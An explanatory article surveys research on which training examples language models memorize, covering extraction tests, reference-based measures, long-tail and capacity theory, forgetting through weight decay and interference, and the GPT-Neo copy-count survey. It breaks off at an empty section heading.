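# What predicts which training examples a language model memorizes

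## What it means to say that a model has memorized a text

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Its developers train it by adjusting billions of numbers, called parameters, until its predictions fit a very large collection of existing text, called the training data. The parameters mostly encode general information, such as grammar and facts that appear in thousands of documents. They also encode a small amount of information specific to certain training documents, which allows the model to output the rest of such a document word for word when given its opening words.

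A model has memorized a training text when it gives that text a higher probability than it would if the text had not been in the training data. Getting the model to output the text is called extraction, and it can fail even when the model has memorized the text. Work on extraction from large language models goes back to 2021, when Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered hundreds of verbatim passages from a trained model. *Training Data Extraction From Pre-trained Language Models* (Ishihara, 2023) surveys more than a hundred papers. Researchers study memorization partly because a model that outputs a stranger's address or a chapter of a novel raises questions of privacy and copyright, and partly because a test can't fairly measure a model that has memorized the answers.

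Models can reproduce only a small share of their training data. The factors usually proposed to explain which texts they can reproduce are the number of copies of a text, how unusual it is, how late in training the model last processed it, and the size of the model. Studies disagree about several of these factors, partly because they measure memorization differently. "Memorized" has several technical definitions, and a text can meet one but not another.

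### Tokens, loss and the training run

Models handle text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given any sequence of tokens, a model outputs a probability for each token in the vocabulary as the next one. The probability of a whole text is the product of these, each token's probability depending on all the tokens before it:

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

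The loss on a text is the negative logarithm of this product, usually divided by the number of tokens. A token that the model predicted with certainty adds nothing to the sum. One with a probability of a half adds 0.69, and one with a probability of one in a thousand adds 6.9. Perplexity puts the average loss on another scale:

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

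Perplexity equals 1 for a text that the model predicts perfectly. A perplexity of 20 means that the model does as well, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

A training run starts with random parameters and updates them many times. For each update, the training program computes the loss on a batch, which is a group of passages from the training data. It then changes each parameter slightly in the direction that would reduce that loss. The learning rate controls the size of these changes. Developers usually raise it at the start of a run and lower it towards the end, so a passage used late in the run tends to shift the parameters less than one used when the rate is at its peak. But the late passage is also followed by fewer updates that could undo its effect.

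A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model's parameters from some point in training, and an epoch is one full pass through the data. Pretraining is the long training run on general text, and fine-tuning is a shorter run afterwards on a selected collection of texts.

### From probability to extraction

Generating text also requires a rule for choosing tokens from the model's probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt gives the same output. Sampling draws the next token at random according to the probabilities, often from only the 40 most probable tokens, so the output can vary.

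The most common extraction test uses greedy decoding. The tester splits a training text into a prefix and a suffix, gives the model the prefix, and counts the text as extracted if the output matches the suffix token for token. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) reports that some studies use 32 tokens of prompt and require 32 tokens of exact continuation, while others use prompts of 50 to 500 tokens and require 50. *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) gives 50 tokens, about 37 words, as the standard minimum length for the continuation.

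Generation probability gives more than a yes or no. For a prefix $p$ and a suffix $s$ of $k$ tokens it is

$$P(s\mid p)=\prod_{t=1}^{k}P(s_t\mid p,s_1,\dots,s_{t-1})$$

If a model gives every token in a 50-token suffix a probability of 0.98, sampling reproduces the suffix with probability $0.98^{50}$, or about 36%. At 0.90 per token, the probability drops to about 0.5%. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to show how fast such products shrink. If the probability of generating the suffix is $q$, then $n$ attempts produce at least one exact copy with probability $1-(1-q)^n$. A 95% chance of a copy therefore takes 7 attempts at 0.98 per token and about 580 at 0.90. A single pass of the model over the text gives the probability of every token, so these figures can be calculated without sampling.

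A test based on greedy decoding scores these two passages the same. A token with a probability above one half is always the most probable one, so greedy decoding reproduces both passages in full. The test can also miss memorized text. Hayes and colleagues show a passage on which Pythia 12B, an open research model, ranked the true token first at 36 positions in a row and second at the next. Greedy decoding left the text at that point and did not return to it, though sampling produced the entire suffix 16.2% of the time.

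### Reproduction without memorization

An exact match proves that the model gave the text a high probability. The reason for the high probability is another matter, and Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, use Bayes' rule to separate two of them:

$$P(s\mid p)=\frac{P(p\mid s)}{P(p)}\times P(s)$$

The left side can be large because the suffix belongs with this particular prefix, as one expects of a memorized text, or because the suffix is common in text generally. For example, a model may well complete "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe" without having trained on that sentence. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das et al., 2025) gives the example of counting from 1 to 1,000, which a capable model can do whether or not that exact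 list was in its training data.

Tiwari and colleagues estimated how often this happens by comparing the probability of a suffix after its own prefix with its average probability after prefixes drawn at random from the training data. For the largest LLaMA and OPT models they tested, between 55% and 90% of the sequences that earlier criteria would label memorized were consistent with common text. That range may be too high, because if a model has memorized a licence notice from thousands of copies, the notice can also become likely after many unrelated prompts and would then be classed as merely common.

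Retraining is a more direct check. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters and collected 50-token training sequences whose second half the model completed exactly. They then deleted every exact occurrence of those sequences from the data and trained new models from scratch. The new models still completed about 40% of them verbatim. Some of these sequences had near-duplicates in the remaining data, differing by a few words or characters; others shared shorter fragments with it or followed a simple pattern. When the filter also deleted passages that shared shorter fragments with the sequences, the share fell to about 1%. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes repeating the procedure on a checkpoint of the open model OLMo-2-1B. Software licences and other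 boilerplate, which circulate in many slightly different versions, were prominent among the completed sequences.

Cooper and colleagues argue that such completions are not evidence against extraction, because training on a near-duplicate of a text amounts to training on the text itself, so a model that completes it has memorized it. The fall from 40% to 1% supports them in most cases, but the models still completed the remaining 1% after the closely similar texts were deleted. Those models were also small by 2026 standards, and more capable models can complete more text from patterns alone.

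### Measures with a reference

Memorization can be measured by comparing the probability that a model gives a text with a reference, which is an estimate of what that probability would be without memorization. *TRAP* (Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) writes most of the published measures in this form and concludes that they differ mainly in the reference they use.

The cleanest reference is a group of models that trained without the text. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, defined counterfactual memorization on this basis. The experimenter draws many random subsets $S$ of the training data, trains a model on each, and sorts the models by whether their subset contained the text $x$:

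$$\text{mem}(x)=\mathbb{E}\left[L(S,x)\mid x\in S\right]-\mathbb{E}\left[L(S,x)\mid x\notin S\right]$$

Here $L(S,x)$ is the performance on $x$ of a model trained on $S$, such as its accuracy in predicting the tokens or the average log-probability it assigns them, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over models. Whatever a model can learn about $x$ from other texts raises both terms, so it cancels. A text that counts to 1,000 should therefore score near zero, and so should a fact that many other pages state.

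Measuring counterfactual memorization requires many training runs. According to the survey *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024), Zhang and colleagues trained 400 models, which were orders of magnitude smaller than the leading models of the time. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues train only two, each on a random half of the data, and take the difference between the two models' log-probabilities for a text. Averaged over random splits, this difference equals the counterfactual quantity, but a single pair of models gives a noisy estimate.

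Membership inference addresses a different situation, in which the tester does not know whether a text was in the training data and tries to tell from the model's probabilities. The simplest rule declares $x$ a member of the training data if

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})>\tau$$

for some threshold $\tau$. The reference is then one fixed number for all texts, and the rule mistakes easy text for training text. Refinements put something better in its place: the loss of another model, the loss on slightly altered copies of the text, or the length to which a compression program can shrink it. Testers often report the probability that a random member scores above a random non-member, where 0.5 is chance. This is a harder target than extraction, since the method has to separate all members from all non-members, whereas an extraction test looks only for the texts that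 the model can reproduce. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) draws that contrast.

The measures share a form but are not interchangeable. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues warn that a high score on one is evidence of memorization in that measure's sense, but not necessarily in another's.

### The matched comparison

Cooper and colleagues keep the model fixed and use other texts as the reference. They show why such a reference is necessary with an intentionally absurd test, in which they asked OLMo 2 32B Instruct, an open instruction-tuned model, to repeat Wikipedia passages pasted into the prompt. It repeated 70.1% of 3,000 training passages exactly, which on its own might be mistaken for extraction on a huge scale. But it also repeated 70.6% of 3,000 passages written after its training data ended.

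Their procedure for a serious test runs as follows.

1. Fix the model, the decoding rule, the prompts and the score, which is normally the generation probability. Choose the candidates, texts that were or may have been in the training data.
2. Collect $N$ controls. These are texts of the same source, format and length that were certainly outside the training data, for example because they are too recent.
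3. Score the controls and rank them. Choose a tolerable false-positive rate $\alpha$, calculate $K=\lfloor\alpha(N+1)\rfloor$ (that is, rounded down), and take the $K$-th highest control score as the threshold.
4. Score each candidate in the same way, and call it memorized only if it scores strictly above the threshold.

The guarantee follows from how a candidate ranks among the controls. If the candidate was not in the training data and the tester drew it in the same way as the $N$ controls, its score is equally likely to take any of the $N+1$ places in the combined ranking, whatever the shape of the score distribution. It passes the threshold only if it lands in the top $K$, so the probability of a false claim is at most $K/(N+1)$, which is no more than $\alpha$. With 5,000 controls and a target of 0.1%, $K$ is 5 and the probability is at most 5 in 5,001.

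That rate is an average over possible draws of controls. For 95% of draws of this size, the true rate at the resulting threshold lies between about 0.03% and 0.2%. The guarantee covers only false claims of memorization, so a text that scores below the threshold may still have been memorized.

The training data of OLMo 2 are public, so Cooper and colleagues could run the test on passages known to be in the training set. They took 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated between January 2021 and December 2023, when the training data end, and 5,000 control passages from entries dated 2024. They tested the 32-billion-parameter base model with a 50-token prompt and a suffix of either 10 or 50 tokens.

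| OLMo 2 32B on Wikipedia | 10-token suffix | 50-token suffix |
|---|---|---|
| Training passages reproduced by greedy decoding | 7.54% | 0.74% |
| False-positive rate set by the controls | 1.84% | 0.04% |
| Threshold on generation probability for a false-positive rate of about 0.1% | 0.95 | 0.0000089 |
| Training passages above that threshold, minus the false-positive rate | 1.06% | 2.64% |

With 10-token suffixes, the false-positive rate is about 24% of the apparent extraction rate. Without controls, all 7.54% would have been attributed to memorization, though the comparison cannot identify which of the reproduced passages the model had memorized. With 50-token suffixes, the false-positive rate is only 0.04%, which comes from a single control passage that turned out to contain older text.

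The lower half of the table reverses the order of the upper half. Long suffixes are harder to reproduce, but more memorization can be detected with them because controls almost never reach even a modest probability over 50 tokens. A threshold of 0.0000089 corresponds to about 0.79 per token, and a passage just above it would take over 100,000 attempts, on average, to appear once. The model has memorized such a passage, but extracting it by sampling is impractical. Cooper and colleagues therefore reserve "extractable memorization" for texts that clear the threshold and also appear within a realistic number of attempts. This distinction matters even more for whole books, where their thresholds are far lower.

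All of this depends on how well the controls match the candidates, and a poor match can make the estimate too low or too high. Twelve of the 5,000 control passages turned out to contain text from before the cutoff. When such passages score high, they raise the threshold and hide real memorization. Removing the twelve raised the estimate for 50-token suffixes from 0.44% to 3.06% at the strictest false-positive rate. The estimate can be too high if the controls are harder to predict than the candidates for reasons unrelated to memorization. For example, an entry about a 2022 event may be easier to continue than one about a 2024 event because the training data include news reports of the earlier event. Counterfactual memorization would cancel that advantage, since the models on both sides of the subtraction would have been trained on those reports. Comparing old entries with new ones does not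 cancel it, so the true false-positive rate could exceed the guaranteed one.

### Four kinds of rarity

Rarity is one of the proposed predictors on which studies disagree most, and the word covers four different properties.

- Few copies: the same sequence occurs once, or a handful of times, in the training data. Tiwari and colleagues tested passages from a public extraction challenge, each of which occurs exactly once.
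- Rare words: in WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, "Starlicide" occurs once and "United States of America" about 500 times.
- Unlikeness to other training texts: a table or a page in capital letters stands out in a collection of ordinary prose, even if all its words are common. *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* gives these as typical cases of high counterfactual memorization.
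- High surprise to the model: Ustaomeroglu and colleagues fine-tuned models on synthetic files about job applicants, in which the answer to one question, the applicant's favourite number, was a random four-digit number that appeared nowhere in the file. The digits are common and the files resemble one another, but no model can expect to guess the number more than once in 10,000 tries until it has memorized it.

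A text can be rare in one of these ways and ordinary in another. Tiwari and colleagues' measure classed around 40% of the challenge passages as common text, although each had only one copy. A software licence may be full of unusual legal terms and still exist in thousands of copies. Surprise depends on the model as well as the text, and it changes during training. Once a model has memorized the applicant's number, the number no longer has a high loss. A study that uses loss or perplexity as a predictor therefore has to specify which model was used to measure it, and at what point in training.

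What predicts memorization also depends on how memorization is measured. Ghosh and colleagues trained Mistral-7B, an open model, on strings from an artificial language whose grammar they controlled, and applied several measures to the same training runs. When they counted a string as memorized once its loss fell below a fixed threshold, the most frequent of three strings was memorized at epoch 6, the next at epoch 10 and the rarest at epoch 12. When they instead compared each string's loss with its loss under a model trained without that string, the order reversed, with the rarest string memorized first. The frequent strings shared grammar rules with many other strings, so a model could predict them fairly well without training on them, and training on them took longer to give any advantage.

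Frequency and similarity to other strings rose together in that experiment, so it cannot separate their effects. In natural text, duplication alone can make extraction and counterfactual tests disagree. Suppose the training data contain a thousand copies of a licence notice and the model recites it on request. An extraction test counts the notice as memorized. A counterfactual test that withholds one copy from training finds almost no effect, because 999 remain, but a test that withholds all thousand may find a large effect.

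## Theories of what a model should store and what it should forget

Theory gives a reason for a model to store particular examples, a limit on how much it can store, and two ways that later training can erase what earlier training stored.

### The long-tail argument

Image classifiers often fit almost every label in their training data, including the wrong ones, while they mislabel many new images. Older theory treated such fitting as a fault. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argued that on many natural datasets a learner cannot reach the best possible accuracy without it. (A learner here is the algorithm that turns a dataset into a model.)

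In this argument, data is a mixture of subpopulations, such as photographs of one bird species in one kind of setting. A few subpopulations are common, but a long tail of rare ones makes up a large share of the data. Many of the rare ones contribute only one example, called a singleton, to a training set of $n$ examples. Fitting a singleton's label improves accuracy on similar new examples if its subpopulation has a frequency near $1/n$, but helps very little if the frequency is far lower. The two cases cannot be distinguished from a single example, so a learner has to fit both kinds of singleton to benefit from the useful ones.

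In the simplest version of the formal model there are $N$ possible items, each with one correct label. A random draw from a fixed list sets the frequency of each item, and rescaling makes the frequencies add up to 1. The learner receives $n$ labelled examples but not the frequencies. Let $w_\ell$ be the number of items that occur $\ell$ times in the training set and that the resulting model labels wrongly. The main theorem is

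$$\text{error}\;\ge\;\text{lowest achievable error}+\sum_{\ell=1}^{n}\tau_\ell\,w_\ell,\qquad \tau_\ell=\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[f^{\ell+1}(1-f)^{n-\ell}\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[f^{\ell}(1-f)^{n-\ell}\right]}$$

where $f$ is the frequency of an item and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over its possible values. The fraction $\tau_\ell$ is the expected frequency of an item that has occurred $\ell$ times in $n$ examples. It is therefore the probability that the next example is that item, which is exactly what a wrong label on the item adds to the error.

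The added error depends on how item frequencies are distributed. In a Zipf distribution, the $i$-th most common item has a frequency proportional to $1/i$. With 50,000 possible items and 50,000 examples, about 17% of the examples are singletons, and each singleton the learner mislabels adds about $0.47/n$ to its error. A learner that guesses among ten equally common labels gets nine in ten singletons wrong. This adds about $0.17\times0.47\times0.9$, or 7 percentage points, to an unavoidable error of about 15%.

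The loss in accuracy from not fitting singletons disappears if no items have frequencies near $1/n$. There may still be many singletons, but almost all of them come from items too rare to affect accuracy. The loss also disappears if the learner is given the true frequencies. Feldman gives an example in which half the data come from items with frequency $1/n$ and half from items with frequency $1/n^2$. Only about 27% of the singletons belong to the more common group. A learner given the frequencies could ignore the singletons from the rarer group and lose at most $1/n$ in accuracy. Without the frequencies, a learner that leaves half the training set unfitted loses more than 13 percentage points.

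Two photographs are almost never identical, so the theorem applies to real data only if the model's prediction on a training example is correlated with its predictions on other members of the same subpopulation. Feldman proves this correlation for some linear classifiers and argues that it probably holds for deep networks. The result also covers mislabelled examples, as long as the label in the data is still the most likely one given everything else the learner has.

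A model can sometimes fit a label without memorizing it, because the other examples are enough to predict it. Feldman counts a label as memorized if the model is much less likely to predict it after training without that example. Counterfactual memorization also compares training with and without the example. The argument therefore predicts that examples with few similar examples in the training data will have high counterfactual memorization. Of the four kinds of rarity, this is closest to unlikeness to other training texts. Extra copies of an item increase the penalty for not fitting it, even though they lower its counterfactual memorization when only one copy is withheld.

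Experiments on image classifiers gave the argument some early support. Differentially private training limits the effect of any single example on the model, which prevents it from memorizing individual labels. In results that Feldman cites, accuracy on handwritten digits was 98% with private training and 99.2% without it. On photographs of house numbers, it was 82.7% with private training and 92.8% without it. Private training also adds noise, so the lack of memorization may not explain the whole difference.

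Predicting the next token is also a classification problem, with tokens as the labels. If only one web page gives a minor poet's birthplace, a model has to memorize the place name to answer a question about where the poet was born. But memorizing the page's exact sentences improves predictions on new text only if those sentences recur, so the argument is stronger for facts than for wording. Later theory extends the argument from labels to whole examples for certain data distributions. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) describes such a proof for singletons and notes that it is unclear how closely such settings resemble typical datasets.

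### Combining rare examples

Memorizing a rare example can also help with cases that resemble no single training example. *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (Zhou, Ma and Ge, 2025) studied a linear model in which each example contains a few of a very large number of features. Feature frequencies follow a long-tailed distribution, and the target is a weighted sum of the features present plus random noise. The learner finds the smallest set of weights that fits the training data as closely as possible.

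Most examples in this setting contain at most one rare feature. The learner can estimate the weights of the common features from many examples, then subtract their contribution from the target of an example with a rare feature. The remainder gives an estimate of the rare feature's weight, so a single occurrence can be enough. If a test example combines $t$ features that each occurred once in training, but never together, the theorem bounds the expected squared error by roughly $\sigma^2t$, where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance. Without noise, the error approaches zero as the training set grows.

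The proof depends on the model being linear, because a linear model combines features correctly once it has the right weight for each. Zhou and colleagues tested neural networks on a related task, adding three handwritten digits, where 9 was the rarest digit in training. A network that processed each digit separately before combining the results could handle new combinations containing a 9, while a network that took all three images as one input did much worse. They then added handwritten characters that each occurred only once in training. The network with separate processing also gave correct answers for pairs of these characters, but only if it had memorized the training data. Strong weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each update, prevented memorization and lowered accuracy on the pairs.

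### How much a model can store

The long-tail theorem places no limit on storage, and the linear model has more parameters than training examples, but language models have far fewer parameters than training tokens. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much information a model can hold about particular training texts.

They measured memorization in bits, using the link between prediction and compression. If a model gives a text the probability $P$, a compression program can use the model to encode the text in about $-\log_2P$ bits. Memorization is the number of bits saved by using the trained model instead of a reference that contains only the general patterns in the data.

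For ordinary text it is hard to know what the reference should be. Morris and colleagues avoided the problem by training on random sequences, in which every token is an independent draw from a vocabulary of $V$ equally likely tokens. There are no patterns to learn, so a model can predict a sequence better than chance only by storing information about it. For $N$ sequences of $S$ tokens each,

$$\text{bits stored}=NS\log_2V+\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log_2P(x_i)$$

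Each sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, or 11 bits per token, for a total of 704 bits. The models had between 100,000 and 20 million parameters. They memorized small datasets completely, but as the datasets grew, the total number of stored bits levelled off. A model with 6.86 million parameters stopped at about 25 million bits, equivalent to some 36,000 complete sequences.

The plateau rose almost in proportion to the number of parameters, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with one billion parameters could therefore store

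$$\frac{10^9\times3.6}{8}=4.5\times10^8\text{ bytes}$$

or 450 megabytes. Training with 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the added precision did not go into storage.

All these figures are lower bounds, because training may not find the parameter values that store the most. They also depend on the test. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), a similar experiment with random labels gave about 0.8 bits per parameter, which would be only 100 megabytes for the billion-parameter model. *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) gives 2 to 4 bits as typical, or 250 to 500 megabytes.

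The limit applies to the whole training set, so a larger set leaves less room per text. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could hold 3.6 gigabytes, or about 0.002 bits per training token. Suppose a 50-token passage contains 150 bits of information that general patterns do not predict. Even if the model stored nothing else, it could hold only about 190 million such passages, or 0.06% of its training data. Doubling the training data would halve that share. The limit is therefore one possible cause of dilution, in which the same number of copies of a text produces weaker memorization in a larger training set.

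Capacity limits how much a model can store, but it doesn't determine which texts the model stores. Training favours texts with many copies, because using 150 bits to store a passage with 1,000 copies lowers the total loss 1,000 times as much as using them for a passage with one copy. If capacity limits memorization, then larger models should memorize more, models trained on larger datasets should memorize less per text, and repeated texts should have an advantage that matters most when capacity is scarce.

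Morris and colleagues repeated the experiment on deduplicated web text. Memorization again increased with model size and decreased with training set size. Models trained on very small sets completed every training sequence from its first 32 tokens. Those trained on the largest sets completed training sequences no more often than new ones, so their successes came from general patterns. A formula fitted to these runs predicts that loss-based membership inference does no better than chance on an average text when a model is trained on 100 or more tokens per parameter, a ratio that current models reach. This prediction does not cover texts with many copies, because the experiment excluded them.

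A full model can still learn new material, but only by losing some of the old. Marek and colleagues trained a model with 6 million parameters on 100 billion tokens of mostly English text, about 17,000 tokens per parameter, and then fine-tuned it on Spanish while penalizing changes in its predictions on text it had generated. Even so, its Spanish improved only as its English got worse, whereas a model they had trained on 20 tokens per parameter could improve in Spanish without getting worse in English.

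### Fading through weight decay

Forgetting does not require a full model. Weight decay can erode the effect of any training text, however much capacity is free. Most developers train language models with AdamW, an optimizer, which is the rule that turns the gradient of the loss into changes to the parameters. For a single parameter $w$, update $t$ is

$$w_t=(1-\eta_t\lambda)\,w_{t-1}-\eta_tu_t$$

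where $\eta_t$ is the learning rate, $\lambda$ is the strength of the weight decay and $u_t$ is the direction of the update, which AdamW calculates from recent gradients. The first term shrinks the old value of the parameter, and the second adds what the model learns from the current batch. Substituting the same equation for $w_{t-1}$, then for $w_{t-2}$ and so on back to the start, gives the final value after $T$ updates:

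$$w_T=w_0\prod_{j=1}^{T}(1-\eta_j\lambda)-\sum_{s=1}^{T}c_su_s,\qquad c_s=\eta_s\prod_{j=s+1}^{T}(1-\eta_j\lambda)$$

The final parameter is a weighted sum of all past updates, plus what remains of its random starting value. Wang and Aitchison (2024), in *How to set AdamW's weight decay*, showed that this sum is a moving average over roughly the last $1/(\eta\lambda)$ updates. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Straight to Zero*, derived the weight of each update when the learning rate changes during the run.

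At a constant learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, each update multiplies all earlier contributions to the weights by $1-0.00003$. A contribution halves after $k$ updates, where $(1-0.00003)^k=1/2$, so $k\approx\ln2/0.00003$, or about 23,000. After 100,000 updates, about 5% of it remains.

Whether 23,000 updates is a long time depends on the length of the run. In *Power Lines*, Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) express the averaging period as a fraction of the run, $B/(\eta\lambda D)$, where $B$ is the number of tokens in a batch and $D$ the number in the whole run. In a run of 100,000 updates with the settings above, the fraction is one third. They found that the best fraction follows a power law in the number of training tokens per parameter. Developers who tune the decay for performance therefore also change how long old updates last.

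The table compares $c_s$, as a fraction of the peak learning rate, under a constant learning rate and a falling one for a run of 100,000 updates. It leaves out the usual rise at the start.

| Learning rate | Weight decay | First update | Halfway | 90% through | Last update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant at 0.0003 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.74 | 1 |
| Falling linearly from 0.0003 to 0 | 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.10 | 0 |
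| Constant at 0.0003 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Falling linearly from 0.0003 to 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0 |

With a falling learning rate and a weight decay of 0.1, updates about 42% of the way through the run have the largest weight. In a run ten times as long, the peak would come at about 82%. This contradicts the idea that a model best retains what it processed last.

These weights describe how much of an update remains in the parameters, but memorization need not follow them exactly. The direction $u_s$ depends on the parameters at the time, which the moving average leaves out. Shrinking all parameters together has little effect in networks that normalize their internal signals, so the effect of an old contribution depends on its size relative to newer ones. Grammar and common facts survive because later texts keep renewing them, but nothing renews a passage that occurs once and has nothing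 similar after it.

### Interference from later texts

Later updates can also directly lower the probability of a memorized text. In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) proved a theorem about this effect for a simplified network without weight decay. They used it to help argue for a training method that confines memorized content to separate neurons.

The theorem concerns the logit of the token that continues a memorized text. A logit is the score that a model converts into a probability, so a higher logit makes the token more likely. Training changes only the final layer of the simplified network, one text at a time. Each text has a vector of internal activations, $z$ for the memorized text and $z_j$ for a later text $j$. If text $j$ continues with a different token, training on it changes the memorized token's logit by

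$$-\eta\,q_j\,(z_j\cdot z)$$

where $q_j$ is the probability that the model gives the memorized token as the continuation of text $j$. Training on text $j$ raises the probability of its own next token at the expense of all the others. The more similar the two sets of activations, the more of that reduction carries over to the memorized text.

If the similarity $z_j\cdot z$ is always at least $\epsilon$ and the probability $q_j$ always at least $c_{\min}$, the effects of $m$ later updates add up to

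$$\text{logit after }m\text{ updates}\;\le\;\text{logit before}-\eta\,m\,\epsilon\,c_{\min}$$

The guaranteed amount of forgetting grows with the learning rate, the number of later updates and their similarity to the memorized text. It may be very small, because $c_{\min}$ is a lower bound on the probability of one token among many. The proof also assumes that the activations have length 1, that the parameters remain bounded and that the vectors for different tokens are at right angles. A real network changes in all its layers at once, so the theorem illustrates the mechanism but does not measure its strength. Ghosal and colleagues also observed forgetting in a small language model that was trained on the same story every 40 updates. Its loss on the story fell with each repetition and rose again between repetitions.

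The theorem excludes later texts with the same next token, but the same calculation applies to them. Training on such a text raises the logit by $\eta(1-q_j)(z_j\cdot z)$. A near-duplicate therefore mostly strengthens the model's memory of a text, while a text that begins similarly but continues differently weakens it. A text with unrelated activations does neither, so being unlike other training texts should protect a memorized text from interference. The long-tail argument also predicts strong memorization of unusual texts, but its reason is that nothing else in the data supplies the same information.

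### Training order without weight decay

The two mechanisms are hard to tell apart when the learning rate is constant and weight decay is on, because both favour texts from late in the run. Without weight decay, every factor in the product equals 1, so $c_s=\eta_s$ and each update keeps its full size to the end of the run. Fading then predicts that training order matters only through the learning rate. Order should have no effect if the rate is constant, and early texts should have the advantage if it falls.

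Interference from later updates occurs even without weight decay. At a constant learning rate, early texts are at a disadvantage because more updates follow them. When the learning rate falls, the damage to a text depends on the sum of the learning rates over the remaining updates. Halfway through a linear fall to zero, a quarter of the run's total remains, so a text seen then loses far less to interference than one seen at the start. But its own update is also half as large, so the best position for memorization depends on which effect is stronger.

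*Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (Bergsma, Dey and Hestness, 2025) combines fading with a related mechanism, minimizer drift. As training continues, the parameter values that would best fit an old batch change, so an old update can lose its usefulness even if it remains in the parameters at full size. The paper models retention of a batch seen at a fraction $t$ of the run as proportional to $\sqrt{c(t)}\,t^m$, where $c(t)$ is the weight from the moving average and a larger $m$ means more drift. Without weight decay and with a learning rate that falls linearly to zero, modeled retention peaks at $t=m/(m+\tfrac12)$. The peak is at the start of the run when there is no drift and two thirds of the way through when $m=1$.

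An experiment could separate these effects by training without weight decay at a constant learning rate, placing the same text early in one run and late in another. If fading alone causes forgetting, the model should retain the text equally well in both runs. Better retention of the late text would suggest interference or drift, although the early text also reaches a model that has learned less, which could hurt its retention. To test for interference specifically, the experimenter could keep the text in the same position and vary what follows it. Under interference, later texts that begin the same way but continue differently should weaken the memory more than unrelated texts do, whereas fading alone predicts no difference.

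## Surveys of released models: number of copies and model size

Researchers can test the capacity limit's predictions about model size, training set size and copy count without training a model. They take a released model whose training data they can search, sample texts from that data and count how many they can extract from the model.

### The GPT-Neo survey

Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) set the pattern for later surveys in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*. They tested four open GPT-Neo models, with 125 million, 1.3 billion, 2.7 billion and 6 billion parameters. All four were trained on the Pile, a public 825-gigabyte collection of books, web pages, code and other text.

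Heavily duplicated sequences make up so little of the Pile that a uniform sample of 50,000 might contain almost none. Carlini and colleagues therefore sorted sequences into narrow bands by copy count, such as 6 to 8 copies or 724 to 861, and drew 1,000 from each band. Repeating this for lengths of up to 500 tokens gave about 500,000 sequences. They prompted the model with all but the last 50 tokens of each sequence and checked whether greedy decoding reproduced those 50 exactly.

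The share of sequences extracted rose with three factors:

- Model size: each tenfold increase in parameters added 19 percentage points.
- Copy count: the models rarely completed sequences with only a few copies, and the share climbed steadily across the range tested, from 2 to 900 copies.
- Prompt length: the largest model completed 33% of sequences after a 50-token prompt and 65% after a 450-token prompt.

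All three relations were roughly log-linear, which means that multiplying the factor by a fixed amount adds a fixed number of percentage points. For model size $N$ and a starting size $N_0$,

$$\text{share}(N)=\text{share}(N_0)+19\log_{10}\frac{N}{N_0}$$

The model with 1.3 billion parameters completed 40% of the sample. Doubling its size adds $19\times0.301$, or 5.7 percentage points, so the formula gives about 46% at 2.6 billion parameters and 51% at 5.2 billion. Each doubling adds the same number of points, but the second takes twice as many extra parameters. The formula reaches 100% at about 1.9 trillion parameters, so it can't hold beyond that size.

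These percentages come from a sample with far more duplicates than the Pile. Carlini and colleagues also drew a uniform sample, in which the largest model reproduced the last 50 tokens of 7% of 1,000-token sequences and the smallest model did so for 4%. In that sample, a 48-fold increase in size added only 3 points, so the 19-point slope does not apply to ordinary training text.

A longer prompt lets the tester extract more of what the model has already memorized but, unlike the other factors, doesn't change the model.

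Larger models also predict new text better, which could produce the same pattern without more memorization. To check this, Carlini and colleagues gave the same prompts to GPT-2 models, which are older and were trained on different web text. The largest GPT-2 model completed about 6% of the sample, compared with 40% for the GPT-Neo model of similar size, and GPT-2's share did not grow with model size. Most of GPT-2's correct completions were number sequences, repeated tokens and common phrases.

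The larger GPT-Neo models memorized most of what the smaller ones had, and more. In one comparison, the smallest model completed 4,812 sequences, and the largest completed 14,792, including all but 293 of the smallest model's. One of those 293 was a conference announcement that broke off at "United Kingdo". The smallest model reproduced the typo, but the largest corrected it, so its output did not match the training text.

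### Copy counts in other models

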